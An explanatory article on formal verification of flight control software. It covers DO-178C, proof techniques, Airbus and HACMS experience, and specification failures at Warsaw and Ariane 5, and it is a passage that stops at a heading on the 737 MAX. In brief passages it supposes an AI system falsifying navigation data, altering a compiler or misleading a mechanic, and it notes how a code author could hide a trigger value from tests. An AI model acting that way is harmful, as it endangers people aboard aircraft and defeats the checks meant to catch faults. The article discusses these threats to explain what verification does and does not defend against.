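# Can formal verification protect aircraft software from failures caused by AI?

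## Aircraft control software, proofs, and the ways AI enters

Formal verification means proving mathematically that every behaviour of a modelled program satisfies a stated specification. Testing checks a program's results on some inputs against what the engineers expected, while a proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought to test. This is useful for aircraft because a fault in the software that moves the control surfaces can destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard. Artificial intelligence now affects such software in several ways: language models write code and proofs, trained networks are candidates for cockpit tasks, and AI systems can act on the data and people that an aircraft depends on. How far a proof protects against the resulting errors depends on which properties have been proved and what they have been proved about.

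### What flight control software does

In an older airliner, the pilot's controls pull cables and open hydraulic valves to move the control surfaces: the elevators on the tail, which pitch the nose up or down; the ailerons on the wings, which roll the aircraft; and the rudder. A fly-by-wire aircraft puts computers between the controls and the surfaces. According to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the flight control computers on an Airbus read the pilot's sidestick together with speed, altitude, attitude and the position of the flaps and landing gear. They calculate how far each surface should move and send the result as an electrical signal to a hydraulic actuator. The A320 has seven such computers, any one of which can control the aircraft in the most basic mode.

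In normal flight, an Airbus pilot pushes or pulls the sidestick to command a load factor (the force on the aircraft in multiples of gravity), and the software finds the elevator angle that produces it. The software also keeps the aircraft within fixed limits. On the A330, the type that SKYbrary describes in most detail, the nose can rise no more than 30 degrees above the horizon and drop no more than 15 degrees below it, and the bank angle stops at 67 degrees even with the stick fully to one side. When sensors or computers fail, the software drops from this "normal law" to an "alternate law" with fewer protections, and after further failures to a "direct law" with none, in which the control surfaces simply follow the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls grow heavier as the pilot nears a limit, but the pilot can still exceed it with enough force. The two manufacturers therefore have different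 requirements for the same danger, and mathematics cannot show which is better.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without being commanded to. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost only a little height, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected elevator aileron computers before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which renewed the order, lists a malfunction of that computer as a possible contributing factor and describes the worst case as an elevator movement that exceeds what the structure can bear. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a matching order. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, about 550 of which might need the change.

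Aviation Week reported in *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* that the aircraft had the newest version of the computer's software. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data, and that reverting to the previous version removed the risk. So an elevator command can go wrong because of an error in the program or because the data in the computer running it has been corrupted.

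### From a hazard to a binary

Engineers make many decisions before flight code is written. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the traditional process for critical systems in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Engineers first describe the environment, which includes the airframe, the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the people involved. They then write system requirements, which state the effects the system should have on that environment. For example, an autopilot in altitude-hold mode should keep the aircraft within a given range of heights. Next, they look for hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an uncommanded pitch down, and write safety requirements that constrain the system to remove or reduce each one.

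Validation comes at this point and checks that the requirements express what people need. Verification comes later and checks whether the finished program meets those requirements. The process ends with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

For one small piece of software the chain might run like this:

1. Hazard: the elevator moves so far that the tail breaks.
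2. System requirement: the elevator never moves beyond the angle the structure can take.
3. Software requirement: whatever angle the rest of the software asks for, the angle sent to the actuator stays between -25 and 25 degrees.
4. Source code: a programmer writes a function that meets the software requirement.
5. Binary: a compiler, which is itself a program, translates the source code into the instructions that the processor executes.

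The aircraft runs only the compiled binary, and each step leading to it can fail separately. An analyst can miss a hazard, an engineer can pick the wrong angle, a programmer can get the comparison backwards, and a compiler can mistranslate correct code. A proof that the source code meets the software requirement addresses only the programmer's mistake. Software tools therefore need some scrutiny of their own. In tool qualification, a certification authority accepts that people may rely on a tool's output without checking it further.

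Authorities judge the chain as a whole. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software by its role in a specific aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings rather than in its code. The main standard for the software is DO-178C, which both agencies recognise. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the standard consists of objectives for the development process, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met.

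### Assurance levels and the one-in-a-billion target

The worse the possible outcome, the more evidence the authorities want. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety rule for equipment and systems in large airliners, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives each an allowable probability. Airborne software has a matching design assurance level, from A to E. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) pairs levels A, B and C with the three worst classes, and *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by the tool vendor Rapita Systems, gives the full scale.

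| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowable average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people; crew may no longer cope | On the order of 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | On the order of 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
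| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 1 in 1,000 or less (for reference only) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The target in the top row applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, and an aircraft has many of them, so the common summary "one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours" is imprecise. The figure comes from the number of hours a whole fleet flies in its lifetime, and it is far too small for testing to confirm directly.

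In addition to the numerical limit, a second rule requires that no single failure have a catastrophic result. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers therefore worry about common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. For example, having seven computers gives little protection against a programming mistake that they all contain.

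Software fits awkwardly into a table of probabilities because programs do not wear out. Rushby argues that a software fault always causes a failure when the right circumstances arise, and that only the circumstances have a probability. Level A therefore stands for a heavier burden of evidence that the software is correct, not a measured failure rate. The FAA similarly reasons that nobody can test every state of a complex system, because the states can't be listed or are too numerous. Manufacturers therefore use "development assurance", a planned effort to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Formal verification can supply part of the evidence of correctness, because it can check a given property in every state, which testing cannot do.

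### Specifications, models and proofs

A specification states precisely what the program must do or must never do. Engineers prove that the program meets it, so it has to be exact enough for mathematics; "the aircraft should handle well" is too vague. They also need a mathematical description of the program, the machine it runs on and whatever surroundings matter. This description is the verified model, and the proof holds within it. The model's scope varies widely. Rushby mentions proofs about abstract designs, detailed models and executable code, and adds that the model may include sensors, actuators, physical processes and even human operators. The proof has to assume whatever the model leaves open. These assumptions about sensors, hardware, people or physics are called environment assumptions.

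A proof about real software can run to thousands of steps, too many to check by eye. Engineers and mathematicians therefore write proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that requires every step to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A much smaller program inside the assistant, called the proof checker or kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof. It applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, so machine-written proofs are less worrying than they sound. Other, automatic tools search for a proof with little human help.

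The checker and the mathematical description of the processor must also be correct. Both are part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on being correct but that nobody has proved.

Every result of formal verification has the same general form:

> If the model is accurate and the assumptions hold, the program satisfies the specification.

Let M be the model, A the assumptions and S the specification. The proof shows that for every behaviour b of M, if A(b) is true then S(b) is true. It does not show that M matches the aircraft's actual computer, or that A still holds in a thunderstorm. Evidence for those must come from measurement, testing and engineering judgement. Rushby, who works on formal verification, thinks the old claim to "prove the absence of errors" is too broad for this reason.

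### A limiter for the elevator

The software requirement from the chain above is small enough to show all of this at work. A limiter takes a commanded elevator deflection u, in degrees, and returns a deflection y for the actuator. (The 25 degrees is an illustrative figure and belongs to no particular aircraft.)

```
limit(u):
    if u > 25 then return 25
    if u < -25 then return -25
    return u
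```

The property to prove is that -25 ≤ y ≤ 25 for every u. If u is above 25, y is 25. If u is below -25, y is -25. Otherwise both comparisons have failed, so u lies within the range and y equals u. These three cases cover every number, which completes the proof.

The proof covers every case in which u is an ordinary number. Processors that use standard floating-point arithmetic can also store a special value meaning "not a number", which results from dividing zero by zero, for example. That value fails both comparisons and passes through the limiter unchanged. The theorem is true of a model in which u is always an ordinary number, but the aircraft may still receive an invalid command. Drawing a conclusion about the elevator itself also requires the environment assumptions that memory keeps y intact until the actuator receives it and that the actuator moves the surface to y. Corrupted data,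 which Airbus suspected in the A320 event, would violate an assumption of this kind even though the proof would remain valid.

The specification also has a gap. A program that returns 0 for every u keeps y between -25 and 25 but leaves the pilot with no working elevator. A specification is weak if useless or harmful programs also satisfy it.

### Three ways for AI to enter

AI can write the software, the specification or the proof. Engineers can read, test and prove things about code from a language model as they would any other code. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that accepting such code with minimal review offers no path to certification under DO-178C. They propose a pipeline in which a language model drafts a program and a chain of formal tools checks it. They report that the pipeline yields evidence relevant to the standards for generated Java code,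 which they call a step toward certification. The developer never has to read the formal models, which saves labour but makes it less clear who would notice if a formal model misstated what the developer wanted. For the limiter, it matters much more who writes the inequality than who writes the three lines of code. The proof would expose a mistake in the code, but if a language model writes 52 in the inequality where the structure allows 25, the proof still succeeds.

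AI can also be part of the aircraft's own software, as a learned component such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, certification requires developers to connect each function to a documented requirement, but a trained model's output comes from statistical relationships in its data. Regulators therefore have to assess the data and the training as well as the program. Bloomfield and Rushby add that verification largely depends on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The question is becoming practical. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported that the European agency was moving toward requirements for particular domains, alongside demonstrations of cockpit,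 safety and certification systems in Cologne.

If a network computes u and the limiter sits between the network and the elevator, the limiter's proof still holds because it covers every number the network could produce. But the limiter also lets through a command of 20 degrees nose-down close to the ground. A run-time monitor, which does more than a limiter, is a simple program that checks a complex controller in flight and switches control to a safe backup when a limit is near.

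Finally, AI can affect an aircraft from outside, without writing its code or running on board. An AI system, either malfunctioning or directed by someone, might falsify navigation data, alter a compiler, mislead a mechanic or break into a ground system that the aircraft relies on. Ordinary safety analysis was not designed for this. The FAA's guidance counts bad weather and the condition of navigation services as external events but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, and separate standards cover security. The probabilities in the table therefore don't account for what an attacker might achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby say complex systems fail partly because their boundaries are drawn too tightly around the equipment or the algorithm, leaving out people, who can do harm by malice or by mistake. If the airspeed reading is false, the rest of the software may request a deflection that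 is well within 25 degrees but wrong for the flight, and the limiter will pass it on, as it was proved to do.

One objection to relying on formal verification is that the specification may be wrong, so a dangerous program could be correctly proved to meet it. The other is that harm may come from outside the verified model, through a sensor, tool, person or attacker that the proof doesn't cover.

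## What a proof about flight code establishes

Engineers mainly use deductive proof, abstract interpretation and model checking to prove properties of flight code. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, recognises all three. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, says in *Relation to safety standards* that the supplement accepts an analysis as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. A sound tool may still fail to prove a true property, which makes more work for engineers but does not hide faults.

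### Deductive proof

For a deductive proof, engineers write a contract for each function. The precondition states what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition states what must be true when it ends. The elevator limiter could have this contract:

- Precondition: u is an ordinary number.
- Postcondition: -25 ≤ y ≤ 25.

As Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, explain, a tool then analyses the program and computes the conditions under which the postcondition will hold. A theorem prover tries to prove those conditions. The limiter can return from three places, so there are three conditions:

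1. If u > 25, then -25 ≤ 25 ≤ 25.
2. If u ≤ 25 and u < -25, then -25 ≤ -25 ≤ 25.
3. If u ≤ 25 and u ≥ -25, then -25 ≤ u ≤ 25.

Only arithmetic remains, and an automatic prover can settle it immediately. The second and third lines depend on the precondition because the tool infers "u ≤ 25" from a failed test of "u > 25", which is invalid when u is the "not a number" value. Anyone who uses the limiter therefore has to show that the rest of the software never passes it that value.

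If the programmer had typed 52 in the first comparison, the third condition would be "if u ≤ 52 and u ≥ -25, then -25 ≤ u ≤ 25", which is false when u is 30, so the proof would fail. Programs with loops take more work because someone usually has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation needs no contract. The analyser goes through the program with ranges of possible values in place of single values. Suppose the sidestick position s lies between -1 and 1, and the software multiplies it by 40 and adds a trim setting t between -5 and 5. It limits the result, then multiplies by 1,000 to send the command as a 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from -32,768 to 32,767. (These figures are again illustrative.)

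| Step | Range of possible values |
|---|---|
| u = 40s + t | -45 to 45 |
| Limiter, when u > 25 | 25 |
| Limiter, when u < -25 | -25 |
| Limiter, otherwise | -25 to 25 |
| y, from all three branches | -25 to 25 |
| 1,000 × y | -25,000 to 25,000 |

The last range fits inside the 16-bit limits, so no overflow can occur. If the programmer had multiplied by 1,000 before limiting, the range would have run from -45,000 to 45,000 and the analyser would have raised an alarm. On many processors 45,000 would wrap round to -20,536, a large command in the opposite direction.

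The same calculation shows that u is an ordinary number whenever the inputs are, which establishes the limiter's precondition. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) report in *Formalise to automate* that Airbus combines the techniques this way, using abstract interpretation to confirm assumptions that its deductive proofs rely on.

The ranges include every value that can occur, but they may include others. For example, y - y is always 0, but ranges alone give -50 to 50 because they don't record how two values are related. The extra values can cause false alarms, which are alarms that no real execution could trigger. The main difficulty with this technique is keeping the number of false alarms low.

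### Model checking

Model checking suits logic that switches between modes. For example, an autopilot might be able to hold altitude or follow a radio beam down to the runway, but must never do both. Three events change its modes. When the pilot presses the hold button, the software turns hold mode on and beam mode off. When the receiver captures the beam, the software turns beam mode on. When the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the software turns both modes off.

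The checker starts with both modes off and tries every event. Pressing the button leads to a state with hold on, and the checker then tries every event from there. Capturing the beam now turns beam on but leaves hold on as well, which breaks the rule. The checker reports the sequence "press hold, capture beam" as a counterexample. The programmer corrects the logic so that capturing the beam also turns hold off, and the checker starts again:

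| Current mode | Pilot presses hold | Receiver captures beam | Pilot disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hold | Beam | Neither |
| Hold | Hold | Beam | Neither |
| Beam | Hold | Beam | Neither |

All nine transitions lead to one of the three permitted states, so the autopilot never has both modes on, no matter how long the flight lasts or in what order events occur.

Real systems have far more states. Thirty independent on/off settings give more than a billion combinations, and one 32-bit sensor reading multiplies that by about four billion. Some model checkers therefore use induction, proving that the property holds at the start and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. In the corrected autopilot, every event turns at least one mode off, so the second part can be proved without listing the states.

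Rockwell Collins used an inductive checker called AGREE on the rules that decide which ground station may command an unmanned helicopter. A standard protocol lets several stations share one aircraft, with different levels of authority over tasks such as setting waypoints or operating the camera. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the engineers modelled and verified two properties. The aircraft must not act on a message from a station that lacks the authority to send it, and it must grant a station only the authority that suits the aircraft's current state and the permissions agreed before the mission. AGREE proves that a system meets its contract if each part meets its own. Engineers still have to show by other means, such as further model checking or testing, that the smallest parts meet their contracts.

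This kind of proof checks a design, so it can reveal a mode error before anyone writes code, but it doesn't show that the finished code follows the design. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* notes that SCADE and Simulink, two graphical languages widely used in avionics, come with verification tools based on model checking and abstract interpretation.

### One property or the whole behaviour

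A proof that a program cannot overflow rules out far fewer faults than a proof that it does exactly what its designers specified. Three faulty limiters illustrate the difference. One always returns 0. Another is correct except that it returns 25, full deflection, when u is exactly 7.3125. The third always returns the right answer but also overwrites the memory that holds the rudder command.

| What engineers try to prove | Always returns 0 | Returns 25 when u is 7.3125 | Overwrites the rudder command |
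|---|---|---|---|
| No run-time error | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
| Output stays between -25 and 25 | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
| Output is u within the range, and the nearer limit outside it | Proof fails | Proof fails | Proof succeeds |
| The same, and the function changes nothing else | Proof fails | Proof fails | Proof fails |

The bottom row is full functional correctness, which means the program does only what its specification describes. The first two rows are proofs of single properties. Both properties are weak specifications, but the proofs are still valuable because an overflow or a write outside an array can make a program do almost anything.

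A proof of full functional correctness rules out hidden functions, whether the code came from a careless programmer, a saboteur or a language model. If the limiter gives the wrong output for a single trigger value, one of the conditions is false and the proof fails. Testing gives much less protection. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random test has one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting the trigger. Testers also measure which parts of the code their tests have run, which would expose a separate branch for the trigger value. But an author can avoid the branch by writing the trigger as arithmetic.

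Even a full contract covers only what it mentions. A limiter that takes half a second to give the right answer meets the contract above but would be useless in flight, so engineers prove limits on execution time separately. The program may also contain code that no input can reach. This code can't run, so it doesn't invalidate the proof, but a later change to the program might make it reachable. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that DO-333 leaves the search for such code to human review or other non-formal analysis.

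### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus has used deductive proof on flight software since 2002. Under its older process, testers ran each small function on the aircraft's hardware with inputs they had chosen, and worked out the expected results by hand from an informal description. In "unit proof", an engineer writes the description as a contract, a programmer writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets the contract. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus specialist, report that unit proof has replaced some of the unit tests for critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. They write that it takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra work of checking the compiler's output, particularly because it makes maintenance easier.

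Brahmi and colleagues print one of these contracts in full, for a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The function must return "busy" if the hardware's status register shows that the channel is busy, "error" if the channel is idle and the error bit is on, and "OK" otherwise. The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once, because the hardware could change the value between two readings, and limits what else the function may modify. The tool checks that the cases cover every possible starting state, then proves the C code correct without human help. The proof establishes functional correctness, the bottom row of the table, for one small function.

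On the two medium-sized projects that first used Airbus's newer process, engineers could verify about 90 per cent of the code by unit proof. About 90 per cent of the proofs were automatic once people had supplied the loop invariants. Airbus had hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Brahmi and colleagues write that it had not done so, and that they were confident of a 50 per cent gain but had no definitive measurements.

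Souyris and colleagues point out that unit proof also misses errors in which one function calls another based on a wrong assumption about what the other does. Airbus has relied on testing to check the program's higher-level requirements, its timing and its interaction with the hardware.

To check whole programs, Airbus used Astrée, an abstract-interpretation tool that looks for run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero and access outside an array. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas ran it on an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours. The first produced 467 alarms, and adjusting the tool's settings reduced them to 327, which engineers then had to investigate. One alarm was for a calculation that might produce values as large as 7 billion, more than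 three times the maximum for the integer meant to store them.

Engineers have to explain every alarm Astrée raises, because one genuine error may conceal others. Suppose X may be zero and the program divides by X twice in a row. Astrée reports the first division, then continues as if X were not zero, because a real program would have stopped if it were. It therefore gives no warning about the second division. If engineers show that every alarm is false, they have proved that no run-time error can occur anywhere in the program.

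Airbus can get that far because Astrée's developers tailored it to flight control code. Such code contains many digital filters, which smooth sensor readings. Early versions of the tool greatly overestimated the filters' outputs, which caused false alarms. The developers removed these alarms by adding a more exact description of filters. Souyris and colleagues later reported almost no false alarms on programs of this type, and successful analyses of 500,000 lines. By 2018 Airbus was using the tool to prove safety-critical control programs free of run-time errors before certification.

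Dassault Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, tried formal proof on flight control software that a tool generates from graphical models. Its engineers wanted to show that several hundred assumptions inside the software, mostly limits on the size of a value, would hold even with abnormal inputs. They proved about 85 per cent of them by abstract interpretation and the rest by deductive proof. Moy and Ledinot estimated that the initial set-up took about a person-month, roughly the same as the manual analysis it replaced. Dassault therefore saved no work on the first release, but saved about a person-month on each later one.

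All these figures come from the companies and tool makers involved, and they cover only a small part of an airliner's software. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) puts the A380's avionics at more than 100 million lines. The evidence shows lower costs, not fewer accidents. Moy and Ledinot state that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements in the two decades after the previous standard, DO-178B, appeared, so proofs could hardly have improved the accident record. People wrote and reviewed that code slowly and at great expense, so its good record is weak evidence about code from a language model. A unit proof of a language model's code would still exclude the same faults as a unit proof of code written by people.

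### HACMS and the Little Bird helicopter

The Airbus and Dassault proofs guard against mistakes. The US defence research agency DARPA tested formal verification against deliberate attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Its flight computer controls the aircraft, and its mission computer communicates with the ground and operates a camera.

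In 2013 DARPA hired a Red Team of professional penetration testers to attack the helicopter's original software. The team broke in within an hour, according to Cofer and colleagues. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by the researchers who supplied the new operating system, reports that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

That system was seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C that controls which memory each program may use and which messages programs may exchange. Its developers proved full functional correctness, meaning that the kernel follows its specification. They had to prove separately that, with suitable settings, no program can alter or read another's data without permission, because the specification itself could have allowed such access.

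Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. They split the mission computer's single 87,000-line program into partitions running on seL4. They rewrote the critical communication and control functions in Ivory, a language that prevents most memory errors, and model checking covered the rules on command authority. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition, and everyone expected it to have security holes. An attacker who took over the camera could not reach the flight computer directly but could send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received.

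The Red Team received the source code, the compiled programs, the design documents, the models and the results of the analyses. DARPA's *HACMS*, the agency's own account, says the team spent six weeks attacking the helicopter without success. DARPA then gave the team full administrator access to the camera partition, to simulate a successful first break-in. The team could not get out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the aircraft.

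In February 2017 the programme repeated the attack in flight, with people on board. A doctored maintenance device in the USB socket released a virus. Tampered camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. Neither attack affected flight safety, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. In its final report, the Red Team said it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components.

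This is the best evidence that a proof can protect an aircraft from untrusted software. With administrator access, the Red Team could run any program inside the partition. The kernel's isolation theorem covers every program that might run there, including camera software written by a language model, even if that software is malicious. The protection doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, provided that the theorem's assumptions hold.

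The proofs did not cover the whole helicopter. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. Only an informal argument linked the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole system, and proofs of the code that carries messages between partitions covered only one type of connection. The seL4 researchers state that their tools did not yet provide an overall proof of system security, although DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The Red Team's failure is therefore important evidence, because the attacks also tested the parts without proofs.

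The designers also excluded some attacks from the start. They assumed that the encryption was sound, that an attacker could always jam the radio, and that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, including one to crash. Someone who stole an operator's identity could therefore have destroyed the helicopter without contradicting the proofs.

The air-vehicle project cost US$18 million over four and a half years, as Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reported. Later work should cost less because the kernel's proof already exists. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2025) describe a newer project that uses seL4 to isolate existing software without changing its source code.

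The HACMS proofs dealt mainly with isolation and authority rather than how the aircraft flew. Ivory protected the rewritten flight functions from crashes and memory errors, but without further verification it gave no strong assurance that they calculated the right commands. Proving that would require a specification of the right commands.

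## When the specification is wrong

To prove that flight software calculates the right commands, engineers first have to write down which commands are right. If they get this wrong, the proof can still succeed. The argument has three premises:

1. A proof relates a model of the program to a specification, and both are formal texts.
2. People write the specification from needs that start out informal, such as "the tail must not break" or "the aircraft should stop before the end of the runway".
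3. A proof can only relate formal statements to each other, so it can't show that the specification expresses the need.

A program can meet its specification and still cause an accident, which is a failure of validation rather than verification. Rushby similarly distinguishes correct software, which meets its requirements, from perfect software, which never fails however long it operates. Perfect software also needs the right requirements.

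The second premise has exceptions. "The program never divides by zero" is nearly formal already, so the argument barely weakens proofs that a program has no run-time errors. Engineers can also get around part of the third premise by writing more of the need in mathematics and proving the detailed specification from it. But nobody has proved that this new top-level statement is what people want. So specifications can always be wrong, but we can't infer from the argument how often they are.

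### Specifying the limiter

The limiter's first specification required only that the output y stay between -25 and 25 degrees. A program that always returns 25 satisfies it but holds the elevator at full deflection for the whole flight. Adding "y equals u whenever u is in the range" excludes that program but still allows one that returns 0 whenever u is above 25, so a pilot who asks for slightly too much deflection gets none. A third clause, requiring y to equal the nearer limit when u is outside the range, determines the output for every input.

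The specification is still wrong, because the force of the air on a deflected elevator grows with the square of the airspeed. Suppose that 25 degrees at 150 knots is the most the tail can take. At 300 knots, the same deflection produces about four times the force, so the safe limit is about a quarter of 25, or 6.25 degrees. For any airspeed v above 150 knots the limit should be roughly:

> L(v) = 25 × (150 / v)²

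The original limiter has a proof of full functional correctness, yet it can break the tail at 300 knots. A programmer might miss this error, though an aerodynamicist would spot it immediately. The revised requirement is that y stays between -L(v) and L(v), where v is the airspeed and L(v) is 25 degrees at lower speeds. The limiter now depends on a sensor for the airspeed. If the sensor reads 150 knots when the aircraft is flying at 300, the limiter allows 25 degrees again.

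Specifications can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | What has gone wrong | Example from the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Nobody wrote down something the software must do or avoid | No limit on how fast the elevator may move |
| Wrong requirement | The specification demands something harmful | The same 25-degree limit at every airspeed |
| False assumption | The proof takes something for granted that isn't true | The measured airspeed is the true airspeed |
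| Weak specification | Useless or harmful programs also satisfy it | y only has to stay in the range |

The categories overlap, and one accident can involve several. A weak specification differs a little from the others because the engineers may know exactly what they want but fail to write all of it down. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from a company that sells formal verification, describes two less obvious forms. A theorem may rest on assumptions that nothing satisfies, a mistake language models also make, or it may hold only because the program never reaches the state the theorem is about. If someone gave the limiter the precondition "u is above 25 and below -25", no number would satisfy it, and a tool could prove anything about the limiter, including that it returns 1,000.

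Accident investigators rarely encounter weak specifications in this sense, because few of the aircraft they examine had formal specifications. The other errors appear in the three cases below.

### A wrong requirement at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

Airliners slow down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the A320 kept them locked until its sensors indicated that it had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

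- The spoilers extend, if the pilot has selected them, when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed or when the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy, if the pilot has selected them, when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed.

It took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress one shock absorber.

Other aircraft had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The aircraft also had an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown. The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The flight recorder registered the left gear touching down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds neither condition held. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which have their own wheel-speed condition,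 and asked the other pilot for help when they didn't work. Once the left gear was down, the spoilers rose and the reversers started, but the reversers reached full power only at 1,900 metres. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots.

The software met its requirements throughout the landing. A proof that "the reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed" would have succeeded, and the statement was true for all nine seconds. The mistake was to treat "both shock absorbers are compressed" as if it meant "the aircraft is on the ground". The commission found that the crew had no way to override the lock in an emergency, and recommended that Airbus look into providing one.

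It's harder to say how much the requirement contributed to the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the aircraft's design had affected those decisions. The tailwind was above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. But the commission calculated that the aircraft needed only about 310 metres more to stop, and it had travelled 755 metres between the two touchdowns. Brakes work poorly while the wings still carry much of the weight, so braking earlier would have saved less than 755 metres, but it might have saved the 310 metres needed.

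### A false assumption on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault began in the two inertial reference systems, identical units that measure the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software was nearly the same as Ariane 4's.

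One part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. On that rocket, the extra running time let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature.

The alignment code calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large for the integer and the conversion caused an error.

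The specification required the unit to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the rocket broke up.

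The units did shut down after every error, so a proof that they would do so would have succeeded. The Board traces the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. That rule makes sense when one unit breaks and the other can take over, but not when both are running the same faulty program.

A proof that the program had no run-time errors might have helped. With no stated limit on the horizontal bias, a tool such as Astrée would have raised an alarm at the conversion. But engineers had already found the danger without such a tool. They analysed every operation that might cause an error, identified seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent, and reasoned that those variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence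 that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

If the engineers had given the tool their belief as an assumption, the proof would have succeeded and been sound for Ariane 4. They would also have had to state explicitly that the horizontal bias never exceeds 32,767, and someone could have compared that limit with the new trajectory. In the actual project, the Board says, the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

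The Board concluded that feeding a unit simulated signals based on the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992. Tests that engineers derive from a specification share its mistakes, just as a proof does. A test that reproduces the flight can reveal things that nobody thought to specify, which is one good reason to keep testing software after proving it correct.

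### A missing requirement on the 737 MAX

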